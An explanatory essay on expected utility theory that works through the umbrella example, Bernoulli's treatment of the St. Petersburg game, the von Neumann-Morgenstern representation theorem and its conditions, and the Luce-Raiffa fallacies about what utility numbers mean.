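# Utilities from Consistent Preferences, and the Confusion of Probability with Utility in Expected-Value Reasoning

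## What are outcomes, probabilities and utilities, and how does expected utility combine them?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of the act by its probability and adding up the results. Philosophers mostly study the theory as a standard for how people ought to choose. Economists have also used it to describe and predict how people do choose, but its predictions fail in many real cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Those failures don't settle whether people should follow the rule.

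In expected utility theory, probability and utility are separate numbers assigned to different things, although people can blur "likely" and "important" in everyday talk. A small example is enough to show what each number is assigned to.

### One decision, taken apart

In the encyclopedia's example, a person planning a long walk has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her two possible acts are taking it and leaving it at home. A state is a way the world might be that she does not control and may be uncertain about. Here the states are rain and no rain. An outcome describes everything she cares about in what she ends up with.

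| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave it at home | wet (utility 0) | dry and free (utility 10) |

Formally, an act is its row in the table, a rule that gives an outcome for each state. The description of an outcome has to include everything that matters to the agent (the person choosing). For example, if she does not yet know whether her friends are going to the beach or to the tennis courts, one outcome should be described as "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" rather than just "I have a bathing suit", because the suit is worth more to her at the beach.

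Write $A(s)$ for the outcome of act $A$ in state $s$, $P(s)$ for the probability of that state, and $u$ for utility. Then the expected utility of the act is

$$EU(A)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(A(s)).$$

Taking the umbrella comes to $0.6\times 5+0.4\times 5=5$. Leaving it comes to $0.6\times 0+0.4\times 10=4$. So the walker should take it.

The 0.6 is the probability of rain, and it would be the same if the walker loved getting soaked. The 0 is the utility of getting wet, and it doesn't depend on the chance of rain. The 4 is the expected utility of leaving the umbrella at home. No outcome in that row has a utility of 4, so if she leaves the umbrella behind, the utility she gets is certain to differ from the expected utility.

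Outcomes can have probabilities too, but only once an act is on the table. Getting wet has a probability of 0.6 if she leaves the umbrella and 0 if she takes it, so "how likely is she to get wet?" has no answer until one says what she does. Writing $P_A(o)$ for the probability of outcome $o$ given act $A$, the formula becomes

$$EU(A)=\sum_o P_A(o)\,u(o).$$

The two formulas agree here because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. When an act affects the state, or is evidence about it, decision theorists disagree over which probability to use, and this disagreement separates causal from evidential decision theory.

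An act becomes a lottery if we drop the states and keep only the outcomes with their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, becomes "wet with probability 0.6, dry and free with probability 0.4". *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives a monetary example: 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 with probability 0.3 and 200 with probability 0.2. The practical difference between a lottery and an act is that a lottery's probabilities are given, as with a roulette wheel, while for an act the agent usually has to supply her own degrees of belief. *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) describes a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still judge how far they apply to the day of her climb.

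### Money and the utility of money

The expected value of a numerical quantity is its probability-weighted average. The monetary lottery above has an expected payment of $50+90+40=180$ dollars. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of utilities. Expected payment and expected utility can rank options differently, and expected utility theory began with a case where they clearly do.

Daniel Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954, opens with the rule mathematicians then accepted, that a gamble is worth its expected payment. Bernoulli then imagines a very poor man who gets a ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected payment is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy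 it at that price. If he was right about both, the ticket's value depends on what the money would do for the person who gets it, as well as on the prizes and their probabilities.

Bernoulli's hypothesis was that a tiny gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If $x$ is wealth, $y$ is utility and $b$ is some constant, then $dy=b\,dx/x$. Adding up these small gains from a starting wealth of $a$ gives

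$$y=b\log\frac{x}{a}.$$

On this curve, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Someone who holds the pauper's ticket and has $w$ ducats besides does better to sell it for 9,000 when $\log(w+9000)$ exceeds $\tfrac12\log w+\tfrac12\log(w+20000)$, which holds when $w$ is below 40,500. A buyer should pay 9,000 only if he has more than 49,500 ducats. A sale can therefore be sensible for both people even though the chances and prizes are the same for each.

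The case that prompted the paper came from Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus, who had put an early version of it to the mathematician Montmort in 1713. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 2 dollars if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 if it comes on the third, and so on. The chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected payment is

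$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac18\cdot 8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots,$$

which is infinite. Every payment the player could actually receive is finite, and three times in four she gets no more than 4 dollars. Yet a person who went by expected money should give everything she owns for a single play. Nicolaus remarked that any fairly reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats.

Now take utility to be the logarithm of the payment, and ignore what the player already owns. The payment $2^n$ has probability $1/2^n$, so the expected utility is

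$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\log 2^n=\log 2\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{n}{2^n}=2\log 2=\log 4.$$

The game is exactly as good as getting 4 dollars for certain. Bernoulli's prizes were half as large, starting at one ducat, so he got 2 ducats for a player who owns nothing. The value rises slowly with the player's existing wealth. With his prizes, the game is worth about 3 ducats to someone who has ten, 4 to someone who has a hundred, and 6 to someone who has a thousand.

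This calculation produces two numbers that are easy to mix up. The expected utility of the game is $\log 4$, about 1.39 in natural logarithms, and 4 is the sum of money whose utility equals that expected utility. Gabriel Cramer, a Genevan mathematician, had reached a similar solution in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli reprints. Cramer used the square root instead of the logarithm, with prizes starting at one ducat. The expected utility is then about 1.71, and squaring it gives an equivalent of about 2.9 ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the paradox reports 2.9 as the expected utility, but by Cramer's arithmetic that is the amount in ducats.

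Cramer's square root and Bernoulli's logarithm both reduce the game's worth to a few coins, so the game establishes little about the shape of the utility curve. A player might also refuse to pay much because she doubts that any bank could honour the larger prizes, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected. And with either curve, prizes that grow fast enough make the expected utility infinite again. Still, the game makes it hard to defend the assumption that people should value every gamble at its expected payment.

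### Rankings, and scales with meaningful gaps

Bernoulli's solution depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Order alone isn't enough, because every utility curve that rises with wealth ranks more money as better, including the straight line that gives the infinite answer.

The walker's decision shows the same thing with smaller numbers. Suppose her utilities are 8 for dry and free, 4 for dry but encumbered, and 2 for wet, instead of 10, 5 and 0. The order is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has $0.6\times 2+0.4\times 8=4.4$, so leaving it is now the better choice.

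With the original utilities, the step from wet to dry but encumbered is as large as the step from there to dry and free, so the walker should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. With the new utilities, the upper step is twice the lower, so she should take it only if the chance is above two thirds. At a chance of 0.6, she should therefore take the umbrella under the original utilities and leave it under the new ones. Two walkers with these different utilities would rank the three outcomes identically but differ in how much risk of a soaking they would accept to keep their hands free.

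Some changes to the utilities don't affect which option is best. If we double the original utilities and add 3, the expected utilities go from 5 and 4 to 13 and 11, and the umbrella is still ahead. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant is called a positive affine transformation. It preserves the relative sizes of the differences between utilities, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does for temperatures. This is why Bernoulli's constants $a$ and $b$ could drop out of the calculation above without affecting any choice. Expected utility theory needs a scale like temperature, on which the relative sizes of differences are meaningful. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness only ranks minerals by which scratches which, so the difference of 7 between topaz (8) and talc (1) doesn't measure how much harder topaz is.

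### From preferences to numbers

Bernoulli derived the gaps between utilities from a hypothesis about what money does for people, and he assumed that one should average the resulting utilities. Zappia (2026) recounts in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* that the later economists William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall accepted that extra money brings less and less utility, but rejected the expected utility rule's averaging because they thought the pleasure or displeasure of gambling could not be separated from the utility of the results.

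One argument for averaging is that over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average gain per round will very probably be close to the expected value. This is a good argument for a casino, but a much weaker one for a person choosing a career, who will do so a few times at most, with different options and different chances each time.

The more influential defence starts from preferences. A representation theorem proves that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by numbers combined according to a stated rule. The simplest one applies to an agent whose preferences over a finite set of options are complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). Her options can be numbered from the bottom up, with ties given the same number, so that the preferred option always has the higher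 number. This would be impossible if her preferences ran in a circle, because an option in the circle would need a higher number than itself. The numbers give only the order of her options, just as the Mohs scale gives only the order of minerals by hardness.

To get meaningful gaps one needs preferences among gambles as well as among sure things. The theorems behind expected utility theory add further conditions on those preferences and conclude that there is a utility function for which

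$$A \text{ is at least as good as } B \text{ for the agent, exactly when } EU(A)\ge EU(B).$$

The utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If the options are lotteries, their descriptions already include the probabilities, so the theorem supplies only the utilities. If the options are acts, the theorem also supplies the agent's probabilities.

We would ordinarily say that the walker prefers to take the umbrella because she dislikes getting wet to a certain degree and thinks rain fairly likely. The theorems make the reverse reading possible, in which her preferences among acts and gambles come first and the utilities are a way of writing them down. On that reading, the higher expected utility does not explain her preference, because it is just that preference in numerical form. The mathematics does not require this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy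 entry on rival theories points out that some decision theorists hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire, for which preferences are only evidence. But because of the theorems, a defender of expected utility can argue for the conditions on preference and no longer has to begin by assuming that people have utilities and ought to average them.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the first theorem of this kind in 1926, deriving probabilities and utilities together. Bruno de Finetti independently developed the view that probability is a personal degree of belief, notably in a 1937 paper. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern revived Bernoulli's rule in 1944 for gambles with given probabilities, and added the proof in the second edition of their book in 1947. In 1954, Leonard Savage drew on both lines of work to extend the result to agents who have only their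 own degrees of belief.

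## How do consistent preferences over gambles produce a utility scale?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to an agent who chooses among lotteries with known probabilities. If her preferences meet four conditions, we can assign each outcome a utility such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The gambles she would accept determine the gaps between these utilities, whereas Bernoulli relied on a hypothesis about how much money benefits a person.

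Suppose an employee's company is about to reorganise. She ranks the four possible outcomes, from best to worst, as promotion, keeping her present job, a sideways move to another department, and dismissal. She can take the sideways move now or wait for the reorganisation, which gives her a 60% chance of keeping her present job and a 40% chance of dismissal. Her ranking alone doesn't determine which option she prefers, because one possible result of waiting is better than the sideways move and the other is worse.

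The theorem relies on one operation, mixing. If $L$ and $M$ are lotteries and $p$ is a number from 0 to 1, then $pL+(1-p)M$ is the lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and to $M$ otherwise. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the employee faces the reorganisation or loses her job at once. The toss halves her 60% chance of keeping her present job, so the theory treats this two-stage gamble as a single draw with a 30% chance of her present job and a 70% chance of dismissal. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* point out that this treatment assumes, before any condition is placed on preferences, that the agent cares only about the final consequences and can work out their combined chances. If the suspense of a two-stage draw matters to her, the description of the outcomes has to include it.

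### The four conditions

The notation $L\succsim M$ means that the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, $L\succ M$ means that she finds $L$ strictly better, and $L\sim M$ means that she is indifferent between them. The conditions apply to all lotteries $L$, $M$ and $N$, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome with probability 1.

| Condition | Formal statement | In words |
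|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $L\succsim M$ or $M\succsim L$ | She can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If $L\succsim M$ and $M\succsim N$, then $L\succsim N$ | Her comparisons fit into a single order. |
| Continuity | If $L\succ M\succ N$, then $M\sim pL+(1-p)N$ for some $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 | Some gamble between a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in the middle. |
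| Independence | For any $p$ with $0<p\le 1$, $L\succsim M$ exactly when $pL+(1-p)N\succsim pM+(1-p)N$ | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. |

Many textbooks instead define continuity to mean that if $L\succ M\succ N$, some gamble between $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$ and another is worse. The two versions are equivalent when the other three conditions hold.

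The proof relies mainly on independence. Suppose a coin toss gives the employee $N$ on tails and, on heads, whichever of $L$ or $M$ she has picked. Carlsmith (2022) explains in *On expected utility* that independence is appealing because she has the same chance of $N$ either way, so her feelings about $N$ give her no reason to pick either $L$ or $M$ over the other. The MIT notes connect independence with consistency over time, since an agent who satisfies it would make the same choice before the toss as after seeing heads.

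### Building the scale

With finitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking has a best outcome and a worst one. For the employee these are promotion and dismissal. Give promotion a utility of 1 and dismissal a utility of 0. (An agent who is indifferent between the best and the worst outcome is indifferent between everything, and we can give every outcome a utility of 0.)

We write $G_p$ for the gamble that gives promotion with probability $p$ and dismissal otherwise. We will use these gambles as the scale, so a higher $p$ must always make the gamble better. We can see that it does by lining up the results of $G_{0.5}$ and $G_{0.48}$.

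| | 48% of cases | 2% of cases | 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G_{0.5}$ | promotion | promotion | dismissal |
| $G_{0.48}$ | promotion | dismissal | dismissal |

The gambles give the same result in 98% of cases. By independence, those cases can't affect her preference between the gambles. In the remaining 2%, $G_{0.5}$ gives promotion and the other gamble gives dismissal. She prefers promotion, so she prefers $G_{0.5}$. The same argument works for any two values of $p$, however close.

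Next, look for the gamble that she finds exactly as good as her present job. She would rather keep the job than take a small chance of promotion with dismissal as the alternative, and she would rather take the gamble if promotion were nearly certain. Continuity guarantees that there is a probability at which she is indifferent, and there can only be one, because any higher probability makes the gamble strictly better. Suppose it is 0.8. Then the utility of her present job is 0.8. Suppose also that she finds the sideways move exactly as good as an even chance of promotion or dismissal, so that its utility is 0.5. In symbols, the utility of an outcome $x$ is the number $u(x)$ for which

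$$x\sim G_{u(x)}.$$

Carlsmith thinks this definition is the main thing to remember about the theorem.

The textbook version of continuity also implies that there is a point of indifference, but the argument takes one more step. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the employee switches at some point from preferring the job to preferring the gamble. If she strictly preferred the gamble at that point, then by continuity she would still prefer it with a slightly lower chance of promotion, so she would have switched earlier. If she strictly preferred the job there, she would still prefer it to a gamble with a slightly higher chance, so she would switch later. She must therefore be indifferent at the switching point.

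The reorganisation gives her the present job with probability 0.6 and dismissal with probability 0.4. She is indifferent between the present job and $G_{0.8}$, so by independence she is also indifferent when $G_{0.8}$ takes the job's place in the lottery. The lottery then leads to promotion with probability

$$0.6\times 0.8=0.48$$

and to dismissal with probability $0.6\times 0.2+0.4=0.52$. So she finds the reorganisation exactly as good as $G_{0.48}$. She finds the sideways move exactly as good as $G_{0.5}$, which is better than $G_{0.48}$. By transitivity she prefers the sideways move.

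The 0.48 is the chance of promotion in a hypothetical gamble that she would find as good as the reorganisation. Her chance of promotion in the reorganisation itself is zero, because it leads only to her present job or to dismissal. Likewise, the 0.8 is the utility of her job, not her chance of keeping it. If that chance rose from 60% to 70%, the utility of the job would still be 0.8, but the reorganisation would now be worth $0.7\times 0.8=0.56$ and she should wait. The two options are equally good when her chance of keeping the job is 62.5%.

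The substitution works for a lottery with any number of outcomes. Say that another employer offers a package with a 50% chance of a post just like her present job, a 30% chance of one just like the sideways move, and a 20% chance of ending up as badly off as if she had been dismissed. Replacing the first two outcomes one after the other gives a total chance of promotion of $0.5\times 0.8+0.3\times 0.5=0.55$, so she should prefer the package to the sideways move. In general, if lottery $L$ gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, the agent is indifferent between $L$ and the gamble whose chance of the best outcome is

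$$p_1u(x_1)+p_2u(x_2)+\dots+p_nu(x_n).$$

This sum is the expected utility of $L$. The agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, because a higher chance of the best outcome makes a gamble better. Bernoulli had to assume the averaging, but here it follows from how probabilities combine, because each outcome's utility is the probability of winning the best outcome in an equivalent gamble, and independence lets us replace the outcome with that gamble inside a lottery.

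Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets all four conditions. Her ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. It is continuous because, as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the expected utility of $pL+(1-p)N$ passes through every value from that of $N$ to that of $L$. It satisfies independence because the term for the shared lottery $N$ cancels when two mixtures are compared.

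Researchers have also put the theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line, among them Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*. Such a check confirms that the conclusion follows from the conditions as entered, and a small error in a condition can matter a lot. Li's continuity condition also covers the case where the middle lottery $M$ is as good as the better lottery $L$. In that case, some mixture of $L$ with the worse lottery $N$ has to be strictly better than $L$, while independence implies that every such mixture is strictly worse. As printed, Li's conditions can be met only by an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries. Applying continuity only when $L$ is strictly better than $M$ and $M$ is strictly better than $N$, as the MIT notes and Carlsmith do, fixes the problem.

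The theorem assumes the four conditions without justifying them. Suppose the employee is indifferent at 0.8 and at 0.5, as above, but still chooses the reorganisation over the sideways move. Her preferences then violate at least one of the conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, concluding that she has made a mistake requires the further premise that the conditions are requirements of rationality, which is controversial. Defenders of this premise often argue that people who violate the conditions will accept trades that leave them worse off.

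### How far the numbers are fixed

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. Replace every utility $u$ by $100u-20$. Promotion is now worth 80, the present job 60, the sideways move 30 and dismissal $-20$. The expected utility of the reorganisation becomes

$$0.6\times 60+0.4\times(-20)=28,$$

against 30 for the sideways move. The comparison comes out as before, when it was 0.48 against 0.5. Multiplying by 100 stretches both sides equally. Subtracting 20 from every outcome lowers each average by exactly 20, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1. The minus sign on dismissal has no special meaning either, since adding 50 to everything would remove it.

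As with the walker and her umbrella, changing the utilities while keeping only the order of the outcomes can change which choice is preferred. If we square the original utilities, the reorganisation has an expected utility of $0.6\times 0.64=0.384$ and the sideways move has 0.25. The squared utilities therefore describe someone who, unlike the original person, would rather wait.

The proof that only positive affine transformations are harmless is short. Let $v$ be any other assignment of numbers to outcomes whose expected values rank the lotteries as the agent does. Call the best outcome $B$ and the worst $W$. Every outcome $x$ is exactly as good as the gamble that gives $B$ with probability $u(x)$ and $W$ otherwise, so the two must have the same expected value under $v$:

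$$v(x)=u(x)\,v(B)+(1-u(x))\,v(W).$$

Rearranging gives

$$v(x)=\big(v(B)-v(W)\big)\,u(x)+v(W).$$

The number multiplying $u(x)$ is positive because the agent prefers $B$ to $W$. This number and the constant $v(W)$ are the same for every outcome, so $v$ is a positive affine transformation of $u$. Once we have chosen numbers for promotion and dismissal, the employee's preferences determine the numbers for all the other outcomes.

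The scale can also extend beyond the two outcomes that fix it. Suppose the employee learns that she might one day become a partner in the firm, which she would like even more than promotion. If she finds promotion as good as a 25% chance of partnership with dismissal otherwise, then $1=0.25\times u(\text{partnership})$, and partnership has a utility of 4. If we had set partnership at 1 instead, every other utility would be a quarter as large and every comparison would stay the same. This is why the theorem doesn't need a best and a worst outcome. A proof in another set of teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare begins with options that include a best and a worst, then drops that restriction.

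### What fails without each condition

If preferences are not transitive, there may be no ranking for utilities to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn about a man wired to a machine that gives electric shocks. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000 and can only go up. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, and he gets $10,000 for each step, so at every setting he prefers to go one higher. But setting 1,000 is agony, and he would rather be back at 0 without the money. His utilities would have to rise at every step and still end lower than they began, which is impossible. If his preferences are reasonable, as some philosophers think, an agent can be reasonable without having a utility function.

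Completeness has had doubters from the beginning. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves said it was "very dubious" whether the idealisation is appropriate. The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness, alone among the conditions, is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, as a standard for how people should choose. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) quote both remarks in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

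We can still describe an agent with incomplete preferences using utilities, but we may need more than one utility function. Suppose the employee can't settle on a single figure for her present job. She is sure it is better than a 70% chance of promotion with dismissal otherwise and worse than a 90% chance, but she has no view about the chances in between. We can describe her with two utility functions that both assign 1 to promotion, 0.5 to the sideways move and 0 to dismissal. One assigns 0.7 to her present job, and the other assigns 0.9. She finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when both functions give it at least as high an expected utility.

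| Chance of keeping the job if she waits | Expected utility with the job at 0.7 | Expected utility with the job at 0.9 | Compared with the sideways move (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.45 | the sideways move is better |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.54 | no preference |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.72 | waiting is better |

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent at 60%, any increase in her chance of keeping the job would make her prefer waiting. But at 61% the two functions still rank the options differently. They both rank the sideways move higher when the chance is below about 56%, and waiting higher when it is above about 71%. The original employee had a single tipping point at 62.5%, but the theory does not determine this one's choice across a range of nearly 16 percentage points.

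*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete ranking of gambles as the comparisons on which a set of complete rankings all agree. This naturally describes a board or a household, where several people with different utilities decide together. For an individual, the set would represent the different ways she could reasonably make up her mind. McCarthy and colleagues prove that with finitely many outcomes, a transitive but incomplete ranking can be represented this way by a set of utility functions if it satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity. When the space of options has uncountably many dimensions, these conditions are not enough.

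Without continuity, an agent can have lexicographic preferences, named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. For example, an employee might dread dismissal so much that she always picks the lottery with the lower chance of it, and considers her chance of promotion only when the chances of dismissal are equal. Suppose the only outcomes are promotion, the sideways move and dismissal. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence. But no gamble between promotion and dismissal is exactly as good to her as the sideways move. Any chance of dismissal makes the gamble worse, and with no chance of dismissal the gamble is just promotion, which is better. So we can't assign the sideways move a utility as before, by finding a gamble she considers equally good.

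Giving dismissal a utility of minus infinity doesn't work, because every lottery with any chance of dismissal would then have an expected utility of minus infinity. She would be indifferent between a 1% chance of dismissal and a 99% chance, which she isn't. No single number per lottery can represent her preferences, even if that number doesn't have to be an expected utility. The lotteries with a given chance of dismissal would need their own interval of the number line, so that they could be ranked by the chance of promotion. There are uncountably many possible chances of dismissal, but the number line can't hold uncountably many separate intervals, because each would contain a different fraction and there are only countably many fractions. Her preferences can be represented with two numbers per lottery, the chance of dismissal and the chance of promotion, compared in that order.

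It's unclear how many people really have preferences like this. Carlsmith asks whether any risk of death is small enough to accept for a good restaurant instead of a mediocre one. He points out that walking a few blocks to the better restaurant already carries some risk of death, even though people may be inclined to answer no. He allows that someone who values heaven infinitely and cookies only finitely may well violate continuity, because she would give up any number of cookies for the smallest chance of heaven.

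Giving up independence does less damage to the ranking and more to the rule for calculating it. An agent who meets the other conditions, with continuity in the slightly stronger form that the MIT notes use, still has a number for every lottery, and these numbers change smoothly as the probabilities do. But a lottery's number need not be the average of the numbers for its outcomes. Suppose that an employee scores each lottery by taking the chance of promotion and adding half the square of the chance of the sideways move. A sideways move for certain scores 0.5, and so does an even gamble between promotion and dismissal. Now let a coin toss decide which of the two she gets. Her chances are 25% for promotion, 50% for the sideways move and 25% for dismissal, and the score is

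$$0.25+\tfrac12\times 0.5^2=0.375.$$

Suppose someone finds two options equally good but would pay to avoid tossing a coin between them. No averaging rule can produce this preference, because if both options have a utility of 0.5, their average is also 0.5. People's choices often violate independence, and philosophers disagree about whether such choices are irrational.

We can also see this geometrically. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes, and we can draw a line through all the lotteries that an agent finds equally good. Continuity alone lets these lines curve. The MIT notes show that independence makes them straight and parallel, which is the pattern a probability-weighted average produces.

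### Mixing things other than lotteries

In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a simpler and more general version of the theorem. They noticed that the proof never uses the fact that the options are lotteries over a list of prizes. It uses only the fact that one can mix them. They therefore started from what they called a mixture set, which is any collection of things where mixing two members in any proportion gives another member. Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, list the three rules that the mixing has to obey:

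$$1a+0b=a,$$

$$\mu a+(1-\mu)b=(1-\mu)b+\mu a,$$

$$\lambda\big(\mu a+(1-\mu)b\big)+(1-\lambda)b=\lambda\mu\,a+(1-\lambda\mu)\,b.$$

The third rule is the arithmetic of two-stage gambles that turned a coin toss and a 60% chance into a 30% chance.

Herstein and Milnor's conditions on preference are also lighter. The agent's ranking of the mixture set has to be complete and transitive. For any $x$, $y$ and $z$, the proportions at which a mixture of $x$ and $y$ is at least as good as $z$ must include their own endpoints, and so must the proportions at which it is at least as good to have $z$. This is their version of continuity. For independence, they need only the case of equal mixtures between options that the agent finds equally good: if $x\sim z$, then $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12y\sim\tfrac12z+\tfrac12y$. Halving again and again leads from there to quarters, eighths and so on, and continuity fills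 in the proportions between. The conclusion, now known as the mixture-space theorem, is that there is a utility function with

$$u(\alpha a+(1-\alpha)b)=\alpha\,u(a)+(1-\alpha)\,u(b),$$

and that it is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The extra generality lets the theorem cover options more complicated than lotteries, including, under further assumptions, acts of the kind Savage studied. It also covers mixtures that don't involve chance, for which independence can be less appealing. McCarthy and colleagues point out that the possible blends of coffee, milk and sugar form a mixture space, but that few people's tastes in coffee satisfy independence. Someone may like coffee with milk better than either ingredient alone, because the blend is a drink in its own right. The employee's lottery between promotion and dismissal, by contrast, will give her one or the other, not a blend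 of the two.

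## What does a utility number mean, and what does it not mean?

The employee's scale put promotion at 1, her present job at 0.8, the sideways move at 0.5 and dismissal at 0. Any positive affine transformation of these numbers represents her preferences equally well, so a statement about her utilities describes her preferences only if it is true on every such scale.

| | $u$ | $100u-20$ | $100u-50$ |
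|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| Present job | 0.8 | 60 | 30 |
| Sideways move | 0.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 0 | −20 | −50 |
| Gap from sideways move to present job, divided by gap from present job to promotion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Utility of present job divided by utility of sideways move | 1.6 | 2 | undefined |

The order is the same in every column, and so is the ratio of the gaps. That ratio determines the odds at which she would be indifferent to a gamble. Suppose she could give up her present job for a gamble between promotion and the sideways move. She would be risking a loss of 0.3 for a gain of 0.2, so she would be indifferent at odds of 3 to 2 in favour of promotion, which is a 60% chance. The gamble's expected utility is then $0.6\times 1+0.4\times 0.5=0.8$, the same as the utility of her present job.

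"Her present job is twice as good as the sideways move" is true in the second column and false in the first, so it isn't a fact about her preferences. By contrast, a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres, because both units start from the same zero. Utility has no natural zero, because her preferences among gambles don't fix a point where outcomes change from bad to good.

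Comparisons of total utility can also change with the scale. Two sideways moves add up to 1 on the original scale, which is more than the 0.8 for one present job, but they add up to 0 on the last scale, where one present job has a utility of 30. Expected utilities avoid this problem because the probabilities in every lottery add up to 1. The theorem also doesn't cover receiving two outcomes together. If that were possible, it would be a further outcome with its own utility.

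### The fallacies in *Games and Decisions*

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), an early textbook on game theory, warns against four fallacies about these numbers. The most basic is thinking that an agent prefers A to B because A has the higher utility. In the theorem, the preferences come first, and the utilities describe them. We gave the employee's present job a utility of 0.8 because she was indifferent between it and an 80% chance of promotion, so the 0.8 can't explain her indifference.

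Utilities can still help someone decide. The employee may have had no opinion about the other employer's package until she calculated that its expected utility was 0.55, against 0.5 for the sideways move. The calculation gives her a reason to prefer the package by showing that her preferences about simpler gambles, together with independence, commit her to preferring it.

Another fallacy is to prefer the less variable of two gambles that have the same expected utility. The employee gave the sideways move a utility of 0.5 because she judged it exactly as good as an even gamble between promotion and dismissal, which also has an expected utility of 0.5. If she dislikes risk, that has already raised the utility of the sideways move, and penalizing the gamble for its variability would count her dislike twice. She can still reasonably dislike variability in money.

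Luce and Raiffa also reject the inference that a larger gap in utility means a more strongly preferred change. The gap between the sideways move and her present job is 0.3, and the gap between her present job and promotion is 0.2. This doesn't mean she would be more pleased to go from the sideways move to her present job than from her present job to promotion, because she was never asked to compare those changes. Her utilities do imply that she would rather keep her job than take an even gamble between promotion and the sideways move, which has an expected utility of only 0.75.

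The remaining fallacy is to compare utilities between people. Each person's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so an outcome with a utility of 10 for Alice and 5 for Bob doesn't necessarily matter more to Alice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to treating an A in differential equations as equivalent to an A in basket weaving.

### Utility as the chance of beating a benchmark

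Utility is also easy to confuse with probability, because the 0.8 for the employee's present job came from an 80% chance of promotion in an imaginary gamble. But that number doesn't depend on her chance of keeping the job. It also falls to 0.2 on the scale that puts partnership at 1, even if all her beliefs stay the same. We can't rescale probabilities like this, because a certainty always has probability 1 and an impossibility 0.

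Still, there is a way to read a utility as the probability of something. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, point out that a bounded utility function, once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has the mathematical form of a probability distribution. Imagine a benchmark outcome drawn at random, which is the sideways move with probability 0.5, the present job with probability 0.3 and promotion with probability 0.2. The employee's present job is at least as good as the draw with probability $0.5+0.3=0.8$. The sideways move is at least as good with probability 0.5, promotion always is, and dismissal never is. These are exactly her utilities. If $V$ is the benchmark and is independent of the lottery $L$, then

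$$EU(L)=P(L\succsim V),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability that the outcome of $L$ is at least as good as the outcome of $V$. The reorganisation matches or beats the benchmark with probability $0.6\times 0.8+0.4\times 0=0.48$, which is the expected utility we calculated before.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi use this to explain why the gaps between utilities are meaningful even though outcomes by themselves are only ranked. Whether an outcome beats the draw depends only on the ranking. The gaps come from the probabilities of the draw, so the 0.3 gap between the sideways move and the present job is the probability that the benchmark is the present job.

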